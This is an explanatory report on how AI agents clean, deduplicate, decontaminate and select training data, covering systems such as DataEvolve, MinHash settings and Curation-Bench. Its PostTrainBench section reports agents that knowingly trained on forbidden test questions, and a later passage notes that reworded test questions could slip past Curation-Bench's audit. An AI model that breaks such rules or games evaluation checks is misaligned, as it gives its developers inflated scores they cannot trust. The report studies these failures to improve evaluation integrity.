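*AutoClean* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to write cleaning rules for a terabyte of Common Crawl pages from 20 domains. The system first split the domains into 723 subdomains, each with a consistent layout. In each subdomain, an observer agent read sample pages with numbered paragraphs and returned the numbers of those worth keeping. Ordinary code turned these choices into paths through the page's structure, such as "the second block in the body", and applied the most common paths to every page. A programmer agent then chose from six ready-made text tools. Finally, an inspector agent checked a fresh sample and sent the subdomain back if too much junk remained.

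AutoClean's rules for 69% of the subdomains passed inspection at the first attempt, but the system abandoned 22% after repeated failures. It cost about $40 per domain and reduced the terabyte of HTML to 14 gigabytes of text. Professional annotators compared the results with Trafilatura's on 300 pages. They found leftover lists of links on 6% of AutoClean's pages and 30% of Trafilatura's, and unrelated lines on 3% of AutoClean's and 18% of Trafilatura's. The comparison is biased towards AutoClean because the sample came only from subdomains where its rules had passed inspection. Shen and colleagues did not train a model on the text.

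One wrong rule affects a whole site. If the observer marks comment blocks as low quality, the Scots comment disappears along with every other comment there. One of the six tools deletes all lines shorter than 20 characters, which would remove both rows of numbers from the table on the wind-chill page and leave only its header.

MinerU-HTML, Ma and colleagues' extractor, combines rules with a small model (0.6 billion parameters). The model reads a shortened copy of the page and labels each block "main" or "other". The software prevents it from outputting anything else, then copies the "main" blocks from the original page. Because the model only outputs labels, it can't add invented text.

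Running even this small model on all 300 billion pages in Common Crawl would take too much computation, so the system groups pages that share a template, has the model label one page from each group, and turns those labels into rules for the rest. Ma and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion groups, which means the model has to process only 0.4% of the pages. They also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on text extracted by MinerU-HTML and by Trafilatura, with identical filtering. Models trained on the MinerU-HTML text scored 1.08 points higher on average across 13 tests.

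### Small classifiers trained on a model's labels

Extraction rules can separate an article from a navigation menu, but they can't assess the article's quality. A large model can assess quality, but only for a sample of the documents. The usual solution is distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the large model's judgements and then uses it to assess the remaining documents.

FineWeb-Edu made this method standard in 2024. Its starting point was FineWeb, a data set of 15 trillion tokens that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, extracted from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Llama 3, in its 70-billion-parameter version, scored a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu* (2024) page lists 467,000 of these labels. An existing small model then turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content,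 and training fitted a formula of the form

score = w · e + b

where e is the embedding, and w and b are the numbers that training adjusts to bring the formula's scores as close as possible to Llama's. The resulting classifier has about 110 million parameters, some 640 times fewer than Llama.

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report says that keeping only pages that scored 3 or more left 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 left 5.4 trillion. Idahl and colleagues note that models trained on the stricter selection matched those trained on the next-best open data set on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with about an eighth of the training tokens.

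But the classifier partly rewards style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of an encyclopedia without changing the information. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages rose above the threshold of 3. Two of Nvidia's classifiers showed the same effect. On 100 pages chosen because they showed the effect strongly, human raters' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama's, so some of the error came from the labels used to train the classifier.

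A single score also discards too much. FineWeb-Edu dropped over 90% of FineWeb, and its preference for science, history and education meant losing much of the business, travel and entertainment text. Developers still use distillation, but they have largely replaced the single score:

- Su and colleagues combined several classifiers for Nemotron-CC, relied less on fixed rules, and had a model reword some pages.
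- *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes three classifiers for German, which separately score coherence, information value and educational quality.
- Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, had GPT-4o mini label individual lines in 20,000 documents, so that their classifier could remove a bad line and keep the rest of the page.
- *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a study of medical data, used two rounds of labels, a million from a mid-sized model and then 100,000 from a larger one.

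Idahl and colleagues built propella-1, a small language model that attaches 18 labels to each document in any of 57 languages, including labels for reasoning depth, commercial bias and personal information. An agent can then write a filter for pages with deep reasoning, little advertising and no private details, and change it later without relabelling the documents. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's labels more closely than much larger general-purpose models did. The comparison used no human labels, so it shows only how well propella-1 imitates Gemini.

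Labelling documents with Propella-1 is much cheaper than with Gemini Flash. *LittleLearner* (2026), which needed to find text suitable for young children, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. Propella-1 needs 10.3 H100-hours per million documents, so labelling the 3.5 billion documents that Hugging Face lists for the dataset would take about 36,000 H100-hours, or roughly $110,000 if an hour costs $3.

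### DataEvolve and the rewriting of every document

A classifier can only keep or drop what it scores, so removing a publisher's legal notice from the end of a good explanation of a disease requires editing the page. In *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) used a model to edit every document in a large collection and other models to work out the editing instructions.

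Their system, DataEvolve, worked on the part of Nemotron-CC that comes from real web pages. A small classifier had sorted the pages by subject and type, and Mi and colleagues took only academic text. They divided it into mathematics, computer science, medicine and other sciences, each at two levels of quality, which gave eight categories and 672 billion tokens. For each category, DataEvolve repeated the following round 30 times:

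1. The observer, GPT-4o mini, reads 100 documents and adds any new kinds of fault to a shared list.
2. The strategy designer, o4-mini, writes cleaning instructions. After the first round, it starts from the best instructions so far and the judge's comments on them.
3. The cleaner, gpt-oss-120b, applies the instructions to 500 documents.
4. The judge, GPT-5 mini, compares 50 of the cleaned documents with the originals, rates each from 1 to 10, and explains what the instructions missed or left unclear.

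Each round used new documents, so that the instructions wouldn't fit one sample too closely. After round 30, the cleaner applied the highest-rated instructions to the whole category. The result, Darwin-CC, has 504 billion tokens. Cleaning shrank high-quality medical text by 44% but left lower-quality mathematics at about 6 billion tokens.

The best instructions listed specific things to delete or leave unchanged. For medicine, the cleaner had to remove website labels and personal names, and copy clinical units exactly. Less successful instructions required vaguer judgements, such as whether a passage was clearly cut short.

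Mi and colleagues then trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of each data set. The model trained on Darwin-CC averaged 44.13 across 18 tests, 3.96 points above the model trained on the raw data and 1.71 above the one trained on DCLM, a widely used web data set filtered by a classifier. But most of the improvement came from four tests (MMLU, CommonsenseQA, MedQA and MedMCQA). The last two columns below are averages calculated from Mi and colleagues' individual scores.

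| Training data | All 18 tests | The four tests | The other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 40.17 | 25.86 | 44.26 |
| Cleaned with lower-rated instructions | 41.20 | 27.39 | 45.15 |
| Darwin-CC | 44.13 | 41.62 | 44.85 |
| DCLM | 42.42 | 25.43 | 47.28 |

On the other 14 tests, Darwin-CC beat the raw data by only 0.6 points, did slightly worse than the data cleaned with lower-rated instructions, and trailed DCLM by 2.4 points. The four tests are all multiple-choice, and the other models scored little better than guessing on them. The model trained on Darwin-CC may have learned more facts, as Mi and colleagues believe, but it may also have learned to pick an option letter, which would raise all four scores at once. Cleaner scientific text alone doesn't easily explain a gain of nearly 19 points on CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday concepts.

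In advance, people chose the source, the categories, the four roles and the models that filled them, the number of rounds, and the criteria for a good rating. They also told the designer to preserve the original text as far as possible. Mi and colleagues report as a discovery that the instructions in every category came to favour cleaning over rewriting, but their prompt had steered the designer towards cleaning from the start.

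The judge's ratings stood in for training results because training a model on every candidate would have taken thousands of chip-hours each time. In one comparison, the higher-rated instructions also produced the better overall average, which supports the substitution. Small training runs might not have been a better guide, because Mi and colleagues found that differences often appeared only after hundreds of billions of tokens and that the ranking could reverse during training.

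They also did no explicit decontamination, because they thought cleaning was unlikely to change how many test questions the data contained. But training on 500 billion tokens covers 99% of the cleaned set and only 74% of the raw one, so the model trained on Darwin-CC probably saw more of any leaked questions.

### What it costs to rewrite everything

The cleaner, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5.1 billion of them for any one token. At two operations per active parameter for each token read or written, cleaning took about

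2 × (5.1 × 10⁹) × (672 + 504) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations.

At six operations per parameter per token, training each test model took

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (500 × 10⁹) = 9 × 10²¹ operations.

Cleaning the data took about a third more computation than training a model on it. The true figure is higher, because the estimate leaves out the instructions sent with each document and any reasoning the cleaner wrote before its answer. The search for good instructions added very little computation. It involved cleaning 120,000 documents, which at 1,000 tokens each is less than a five-thousandth of the full job.

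The balance changes with the size of the trained model. If cleaning keeps three quarters of the tokens and training uses each of them once, then

cleaning cost ÷ training cost ≈ 0.78 × a / N

where a is the cleaner's active parameters and N is the trained model's parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model and the same cleaner, the ratio is about 6%. A developer can also reuse cleaned data for later models. Rewriting everything is therefore a poor bargain for one small model but may suit a large developer. A classifier the size of FineWeb-Edu's, which reads at most 512 tokens of each document, would still need roughly 160 times less computation than DataEvolve's cleaner.

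### Using training results as feedback

Fine-tuning sets are small enough that an agent can train a model to test each cleaning plan. In *LLM-AutoDP*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this with medical questions and answers, partly so that nobody would have to read patients' records. Their agent had four groups of operations, which cleaned text, improved existing questions and answers, generated missing ones, or selected the best examples. It could use any combination of these groups in any order, or do nothing, which gave it 65 possible plans.

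The agent, Qwen3-32B, began by proposing four plans. The system applied each plan to a fifth of the data, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result, and compared its score with that of a model trained on unprocessed data. The agent received the score differences side by side and proposed new plans, usually stopping after four or five rounds. The system cut the search time from 37–50 hours to under five by sampling the data, skipping examples that were already good, and reusing earlier results.

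Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned three larger models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of models trained on the unprocessed data. GPT-4 preferred the models trained on data the agent had processed 82% to 89% of the time on three of the five data sets, and 61% to 66% of the time on the fourth. The agent had left the fifth unchanged. The advantage was smaller over models whose data had gone through every operation in a fixed order. Much of the benefit seems to have come from processing the data at all, and less from the agent's choice of plan. No doctor checked whether the preferred answers were medically better.

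### Typical faults and how to find them

Cleaning tends to remove language that differs from standard written prose. For lower-quality mathematics, the best-rated instructions for DataEvolve's cleaner were to delete slang, greetings and asides and to keep an academic tone. These instructions would probably have removed the Scots comment from the wind-chill page. The evidence on dialects is indirect, but the model trained on Darwin-CC lost 3.1 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the likely continuation of an everyday scene. Mi and colleagues suspect that cleaning had removed too much informal language.

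If the cleaning program removes a dialect that appears on one page in ten thousand, averages over the whole data set won't reveal the loss. The agent can check by running a few hundred good pages in that dialect through the program and counting how many come out. It should also read samples of the deleted text, since a sample of the finished text can't show what is missing.

Damage to formulas is easier to find because a script can test them. Suppose an extractor turns v^0.16 into v0.16 in a wind chill formula. If v0.16 is read as a multiplication, the formula gives a wind chill of −23 for an air temperature of 0°C and a wind of 20 km/h, while the table on the page gives −5. Most pages don't include a table to check against, but the agent can still count the formulas before and after extraction, check that each one displays without errors, and run any code.

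Any model that writes the output itself may invent text, a risk *Dripper* (2025) warns of in models that extract text by generating it. Even careful editing alters wording. In one of Mi and colleagues' examples, "don't bathe or walk in bare feet in fresh water" became "Avoid bathing or walking barefoot in fresh water". That change is harmless, but the same instructions allowed the cleaner to add phrases such as "has been reported" to unsupported medical claims, which makes them sound better researched than they are.

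Mi and colleagues checked for changes in meaning by comparing embeddings of the original and cleaned documents, and found an average similarity of 0.958. That score would barely change if a dose were altered from 5 mg to 50 mg. A script that lists every number, name and unusual word in the output that is missing from the original would catch the error, though it would also flag harmless rewording that someone would have to review.

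Comparing cleaned text with the original can't reveal errors that were already in the original, and cleaning can make those errors harder to notice. Another of Mi and colleagues' examples is a page with two answers to a calculus question. The first is right, but the second leaves out a factor of 2 in a derivative and so puts the maximum in the wrong place. The cleaner kept both answers but deleted the heading "2 Answers", so the two now read as a single text. Algebra software would find the missing factor.

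## Removing duplicates and leaked test questions

A cleaned data pool still contains many duplicate documents. Hundreds of sites run the same news agency story, and each new Common Crawl snapshot repeats pages from earlier ones. The pool probably also contains questions from the tests that will be used to evaluate the trained model. An agent can look for both with similar programs, since both tasks involve finding matching text.

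### Why copies do harm

Extra copies of a page use up training without adding information. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026), a study of repetition in collections of code, cites an experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model no better than one half its size. The repeated text took up only about a tenth of training, so the lost training alone doesn't seem enough to explain the damage. The usual explanation is memorisation, which *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes as the model learning particular fragments of text instead of patterns it could apply elsewhere.

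Copies also distort measurements. Developers hold back some documents to check how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a copy of a held-back document stays in the training set, the check partly measures what the model has memorised. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) raises this problem about its collection of Polish texts from before 1918.

### Exact copies

To find exact copies, a program computes a hash of each document. A hash function turns text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always give the same number, and different texts almost never do, so the program only has to remember the numbers:

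```python
seen = set()
for doc in documents:
    key = hashlib.sha256(normalise(doc).encode()).digest()
    if key not in seen:
        seen.add(key)
        save(doc)
```

The `normalise` step removes differences in capitals and spacing. For billions of documents, even the list of hashes becomes large. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open language model, used a Bloom filter, a fixed-size table that catches every copy but occasionally flags a new document as one.

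Changing one letter changes the whole hash, so this method misses a copy with a different date at the top.

### Near copies

A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash avoids most of the comparisons. With the settings that Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb, it works like this:

1. The program splits each document into overlapping sequences of five words. A 200-word page gives 196 of them. The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either.
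2. It applies 112 hash functions to every sequence and keeps the smallest value from each function. These 112 values form the document's signature.
3. It cuts the signature into 14 bands of 8 values.
4. If two documents agree on all 8 values in any band, it links them.
5. It gathers linked documents into clusters and keeps one document from each.

Each distinct sequence in the two documents combined has the same chance of producing the smallest value under a given hash function. The two signatures agree at that function's position if the sequence with the smallest value occurs in both documents. The chance of this is s, the share of the distinct sequences that occur in both.

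With r values in a band, the chance that a whole band agrees is sʳ. The chance that all b bands disagree is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so the chance that the program links the two documents is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

MinHash with 14 bands of 8 hashes each has about a 92% chance of flagging two documents as possible duplicates if their Jaccard similarity is 0.8, about 77% if it is 0.75 and about 5% if it is 0.5.

Similarity falls quickly as words change, because each changed word breaks up to five sequences. If a mirror site alters five scattered words on a 200-word page, the two versions share 171 of 221 sequences. That makes s about 0.77, and the program links them 85% of the time. With 13 altered words, s is 0.5 and the program nearly always misses the copy.

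Raising r makes a match less likely, and raising b gives each pair more chances to match. The first three settings below use 112 hash functions. The last is from RefinedWeb, an earlier web data set that Hugging Face compares with FineWeb.

| Values per band (r) | Bands (b) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 84% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 8 | 14 | 5% | 56% | 77% | 92% |
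| 16 | 7 | under 1% | 2% | 7% | 18% |
| 20 | 450 | under 1% | 30% | 76% | over 99% |

With r = 4, the program would link most pairs of documents that share only half their sequences, such as two product pages built from one template. With r = 16, it would miss most real copies. RefinedWeb's setting separates real copies from half-matching pairs more sharply, but it needs 9,000 hash functions.

A remedy that takes less computation is to check each link before accepting it. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a multilingual data set, uses FineWeb's bands and then keeps only links between documents whose full signatures suggest a similarity of at least 0.8. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter check, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other.

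No setting finds every kind of copy. If a 5,000-word page contains the whole of a 200-word notice, their similarity s is only about 0.04. After deduplication, the developers of Wieszcz-XIX sampled 2,944 documents and found that about 6% had at least half their content elsewhere in the collection. Their program also couldn't match a clean transcription of a book with a scan in old spelling. In code, a project's history may hold dozens of versions of one file. *Git History Is a Pangenome* reports finding no published collection whose developers had removed near-copies across those versions.

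### Removing too much

Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across Common Crawl snapshots, but a model trained on the result did little better than one trained with all the copies left in. They had at first assumed that more deduplication would always help. They started with the newest snapshot and removed from each older one anything that matched a page they had already processed. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens.

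To find out why, the team trained two models on pages from a 2013 snapshot, one on the surviving tenth and one on the pages they had removed. The surviving pages were worse, with more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. Good pages tend to stay online and turn up in many snapshots, so the procedure had cut them to one copy while leaving junk that appeared only once. When the team deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on this data matched one trained on RefinedWeb. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm.

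This result doesn't rule out deduplicating everything at once. *K2-V2* argues for doing so and then deliberately repeating chosen material, so that developers control how often the model sees each document. *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor to FineWeb, describes using the original number of copies in each cluster of duplicates to choose what to repeat. Deduplication alone helped some languages much more than others, but even languages that gained little from it benefited from the repetition. An agent should therefore save the size of each cluster before deleting anything.

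An agent would struggle to discover any of this through small trials. Suppose a 20-trillion-token set contains every document 100 times. A random sample of 28 billion tokens, or 0.14% of the set, contains on average 0.14 copies of each document, so most documents in the sample appear only once. The repetition would barely affect the trial model but would harm the full training run. Hugging Face used a similar calculation to explain why it tested deduplication on 350 billion tokens. An agent with a small computing budget does better to start from published settings than to tune its own.

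### Leaked test questions

Decontamination compares the training data with test questions. Hashing finds a question that someone has copied with nothing added, but leaked questions usually sit inside longer pages. Developers therefore search for shared sequences of n words or tokens, called n-grams. They disagree about how much overlap counts as a leak:

- *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks, flags a document that shares a single 13-gram with any test question.
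- The Beam developers remove a document only if it contains at least 30% of a question's 13-grams.
- *MeditronFO* (2026), which covers medical training data, uses a shared 8-gram to pick out suspects and then aligns the two texts token by token. This removed 4,113 of 216,285 rows from one collection.
- *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, also starts from a shared 8-gram. Its program extends each match as far as it goes, gives rare sequences more weight, and removes documents that score at least 0.85.

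A rule that is too strict deletes harmless text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model that detects malicious prompts, first compared training rows with its test sets using sequences of four characters. Ordinary sentences share many of those, so the rule removed 92% to 96% of the rows. The paper then switched to sequences of three words. Multiple-choice tests also cause false matches, because unrelated questions can have the same list of options.

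Leaked test questions appear in a small share of documents. In *K2-Horizon*, the worst-affected data set had matches with test questions in 0.026% of its documents. But tests are small, so a few documents can matter a great deal. The developers found 5,218 matches with the test questions of GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school arithmetic problems. That is about four matches per question on average.

### Rewording and translation

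Word sequences can't reveal a question that someone has reworded. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give an example from GSM8K, which begins as follows:

| Test question | Reworded version |
|---|---|
| "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day." | "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day." |
| "She eats three for breakfast every morning" | "She consumes three of them for her morning meal" |

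In both versions, Janet then bakes with four eggs and sells the rest at $2 each, so the answer is $18. The longest run of words that the full versions share is four, as in "muffins for her friends", so a check for 13-grams, 8-grams or even 5-grams finds nothing.

Training on reworded or translated test questions can still inflate a model's score. Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on reworded GSM8K questions, which raised its score from 28.7% to 95.3%. Training on Chinese translations of MMLU questions raised its score on the English test from 54.8% to 80.9%. The researchers trained an old model on little except the test questions, so these results show how large the effect can get. Accidental leaks would normally raise scores less.

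Translation can hide a leak almost completely from a check that compares word sequences. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data overlapped with 27.1% of a Russian test set, but the measured overlap was only 0.07% on an English translation of the same material. Developers can avoid this problem by checking training data in its original language before translating it. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) did this for an experiment with translated web text.

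In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for such hidden matches. They covered all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, and counted any item that would teach a model to solve a particular test question, whatever its wording. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems they used from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The best single decontamination method they tried would have removed 6.5% of the Codeforces matches and under 1% of the MBPP matches.

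Some of these may not count as leaks. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the match was an ordinary function for doing this. Programmers write that function often, and deleting every instance would remove useful training data. Training on rewritten MBPP problems also raised the model's score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that the model had learned something generally useful.

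The results for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, are more worrying. Spiesberger and colleagues rewrote half of its stories and mixed them into ordinary fine-tuning data, with four versions of each story per 10,000 examples. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points compared with clean training. Olmo 3 did no better on a second set of mysteries, but it was close to guessing there, so that comparison is weak evidence. Some of the improvement may come from practice at MuSR's style of puzzle.

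An agent can also search for reworded questions by computing an embedding of every training item and test question, finding the closest pairs, and having a language model judge whether each pair amounts to the same problem. A model trained on several languages can catch translations too. The compute needed is manageable for a fine-tuning set, but Spiesberger and colleagues needed about 380 H100-hours to embed their data, most of which came from a 1% sample of the pretraining text. Their judge missed 30% of the Codeforces matches in which the training item covered only part of the test problem.

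They also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported a score. The developers were specialists with working tools, but they had left this part of their data unchecked. They have since corrected the problem.

### What agents do

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents ten hours and one H100 chip to train a small model for a particular test, and told them not to train on its questions. In a published run on HumanEval, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter that worked like this:

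```python
names = ["has_close_elements", ...]     # over 70 function names

def is_contaminated(text):
    return any(f"def {name}(" in text.lower() for name in names)
```

Each HumanEval problem requires a Python function with a given name, so a training example that defines a function with one of those names may well contain the problem or its solution. The filter is fast and easy to inspect, but it would miss a solution whose function had been renamed, or a description of the problem without code. The filter's list of names also looks too short. Later in the same run, the agent tested its model on 150 HumanEval problems, about twice as many as the filter seems to have covered. HumanEval is public, so a short script could have collected every name.

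All the agents in the study appeared to understand the rule. Some broke it knowingly, but others seem to have been misled by labels. On the Hugging Face Hub, the "train" portion of the function-calling test BFCL contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this, and Rank and colleagues found violations with three of the four models it was training. Claude Opus 4.6 used a public set of programming exercises, some of which derive from HumanEval, although the set's name doesn't indicate this. These agents are now several generations old. A newer one might check a data set's origins more carefully, but the records it needs may not exist.

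Writing programs to find duplicates and leaked test questions is routine work for a coding agent. The agent can also check the threshold for a match by reading fifty pairs just above it and fifty just below to see which are real matches. Deciding which tests to keep out of the training data is harder, because it depends on plans the agent may not have seen. K2-Horizon's developers compared their data with 208 tests but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report. If they later want to report results for another test, they can't remove any of its questions that the model was trained on.

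An agent needs the questions from a private test to filter them out of its training data, but it could also train on them. Developers could give the agent only hashes of the questions' n-grams, which are enough to find a match but don't reveal the text, or they could run the check themselves.

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Curation-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent selects training data for a fixed model. Before training starts, separate software that the agent can't change audits each submission for leaked test questions. It compares the data with the questions and answers of eight tests, using hashes to find exact matches and counting a near match when two texts have an 8-gram overlap of at least 0.8.

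The audit blocks a submission if exact matches reach 10% or near matches reach 20% for any test. At half those rates, it only issues a warning. A submission with 9% exact matches could therefore be used for training, and one made up of reworded test questions could pass as clean.

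## Choosing examples and setting the mixture

After cleaning and deduplication, a data pool often holds far more data than the model will be trained on. The agent has to choose which examples to keep, how much of each kind to use, how often to repeat them and what order to present them in. It writes these choices as a data policy, usually a short program, and tests the policy by training a model on the resulting data.

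### Labelling the pool

A policy can only use what the agent knows about each example, so labelling comes first. The labels usually go into an index, a table with one row per example that a program can search without opening the examples themselves. A row for a page about wind chill might contain:

```text
file: crawl-0412, row 88103    subject: science    type: tutorial
length: 210 tokens             difficulty: 0.91    quality: 3.4
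```

Classifiers label the text's subject, type and quality. To estimate difficulty, the agent can compute a small existing model's loss on the text. This is usually measured in bits per byte, which is the sum of the token losses, calculated with base-2 logarithms, divided by the text's length in bytes instead of its number of tokens. Text with a very low value is often boilerplate and text with a very high value is often garbled, although a hard proof can also score high.

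Using topic and format labels to adjust the mixture helps about as much as filtering by a quality score. *Organize the Web* (2025) compares models of about a billion parameters on nine tests. Models trained on web text with only basic cleaning scored 51.6 on average. Filtering by FineWeb-Edu's quality score raised the average to 54.2, adjusting the proportions of topics and formats raised it to 54.6, and doing both raised it to 56.2. The proportions were tuned for two of the nine tests, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

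### Selecting examples

The simplest policies are rules, such as keeping every tutorial with a quality score of at least 3. Rules run quickly and are easy for a person to check, but someone has to guess each threshold. A policy can instead rank examples by a score and keep the highest-scoring ones. DSIR, for example, scores text by how closely its word sequences resemble those of the target tasks. Ranking tends to pick many similar examples, so policies often set a quota for each subject or add some randomness.

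A more direct approach estimates how training on an example would change the model. Suppose training takes one small step of size η on example z. The loss on a test question v then changes by roughly

ΔL(v) ≈ −η · ∇L(v) · ∇L(z)

where ∇L, the gradient, lists how much the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also lowers the loss on v. A method called LESS selects fine-tuning data by estimating this kind of influence. It needs a gradient for every candidate, which can take much more computation than the final training run.

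The model's loss on an example can also guide selection, and it takes less compute because it needs only one forward pass. A high loss may mean that the model lacks a skill or that the example contains a wrong answer.

### Proportions, repetition and order

To find good proportions, *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) borrows a method from the statistics of blending, in which each source is an ingredient and each trial model is one test of a blend. It fits a formula of the form

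score = Σᵢ βᵢwᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ βᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ

where wᵢ is the proportion of source i, βᵢ is what that source contributes alone, and βᵢⱼ shows whether two sources help or hinder each other. Three sources give 6 coefficients to estimate, but 24 sources give 300, so the method assumes that most pairs have no effect on each other.

RegMix, a widely used method, trains many tiny models on random mixtures, fits a formula to their scores and picks the mixture with the best predicted score. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny models give inaccurate predictions for mathematics and code because they train too little to learn either. *MergeMix* (2026) avoids training a new model for every mixture. It averages the weights of models trained on different data, in the proportions being tested, and scores the merged model. It reports that this matches or exceeds exhaustive manual tuning with a small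 fraction of the computation.

*CausalMix* (2026) points out that a good mixture for one pool may not suit another. An agent that changes its cleaning rules may therefore have to set the proportions again.

Repetition and order can go into the same recipe as the proportions:

```yaml
size: 100000
stages:
  - share: 0.8
    mixture: {web: 0.6, code: 0.3, maths: 0.1}
  - share: 0.2
    mixture: {web: 0.2, code: 0.3, maths: 0.5}
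    repeats: allowed
```

The model first trains on 80,000 examples, 8,000 of them in mathematics, and then on 20,000 examples, half of them in mathematics. If the pool contains only 9,000 mathematics problems, the model trains on each one twice on average. Developers often save scarce or high-quality material for the end of training, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### Curation-Bench

The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) reports far more research on agents that change model code than on agents that choose data. Two of the most detailed experiments on choosing data use vision-language models, which take pictures and text and write text. The methods are much the same as for text-only models, but test scores also depend on how well the model reads pictures.

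One of these experiments is Curation-Bench, which is different from CurateBench, by the data company DatologyAI. In its main task, Kang and colleagues gave agents a pool of 665,000 conversations, most of them about images, from six labelled sources. An agent had ten tries at choosing 10,000 conversations. After each try, software that the agent couldn't change fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the selection and returned the model's scores on eight tests. Each agent had three sessions, and the best try in each session counted as its result.

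| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8 |
| 10,000 examples chosen at random | 31.9 |
| 10,000 chosen by Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| 10,000 chosen by Qwen3.5-397B | 33.2 |
| 10,000 chosen by Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by ICONS | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by LESS | 33.6 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

ICONS was the best published method designed for this kind of data. Kang and colleagues also adapted LESS, a more general method, which used about as much computing time as an agent's ten tries. Training on the 1.5% of the data that Claude Code selected gave 59% of the improvement from training on all of it. The agents also ran the procedure reliably, causing fewer than ten crashes in over 500 tries.

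Part of Claude Code's lead over random choice is luck. The scores of ten random sets had a mean of 31.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If n sets are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve, the expected score of the luckiest is

mean + cₙ × standard deviation

where cₙ is about 1.54 for ten sets. That gives 31.9 + 1.54 × 0.3 ≈ 32.4, and the best random set in the experiment did in fact score 32.5. An agent that chose at random ten times and reported its best result would therefore gain half a point with no skill at all. Claude Code's real advantage over random choice is about 1.3 points, not 1.8.

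The same correction removes its lead over ICONS, whose 33.3 is an average rather than a best result. If ICONS had the same spread, its best result in ten tries would be expected to be about 33.8.

The record of one Claude Code session shows how the agent searched. It began by balancing the sources and dropping conversations without images, which scored 33.06. It then tried favouring long replies, which scored 32.88. After that it changed almost nothing but the ratios between sources:

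| Try | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 examples from each of the five image sources | 33.23 |
| 6 | 2,500 from the largest photo collection, 1,875 from each of the others | 33.63 |
| 8 | slightly more from the sources about reading text in images | 33.70 |
| 10 | slightly more from two of the question-answering sources | 33.74 |

The last two improvements, of 0.07 and 0.04 points, are far smaller than the spread between random sets. Across all its sessions, Claude Code switched to a new kind of policy in only 27% of tries. In their notes, the agents gave reasons such as increasing diversity, but seldom tied the next change to specific evidence.

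In another session, the agent reran its best policy with a different random seed, the arbitrary number that determines which examples a random draw picks. The score fell from 33.1 to 32.3. The agent noted that the seed mattered, then suggested testing whether "higher seeds produce better draws", although the size of a seed has no bearing on the quality of the draw.

### Making the agent adapt published methods

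Kang and colleagues then added four kinds of guidance, which they call scaffolds, and ran Claude Code again.

| Guidance | Tries using a new kind of policy (%) | Average result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| A list of possible strategies | 43 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Summaries of research papers, to use if helpful | 38 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| A rule to justify every change with evidence | 34 | 32.9 | 33.3 |
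| A rule to adapt a published method every time | 67 | 34.0 | 34.9 |

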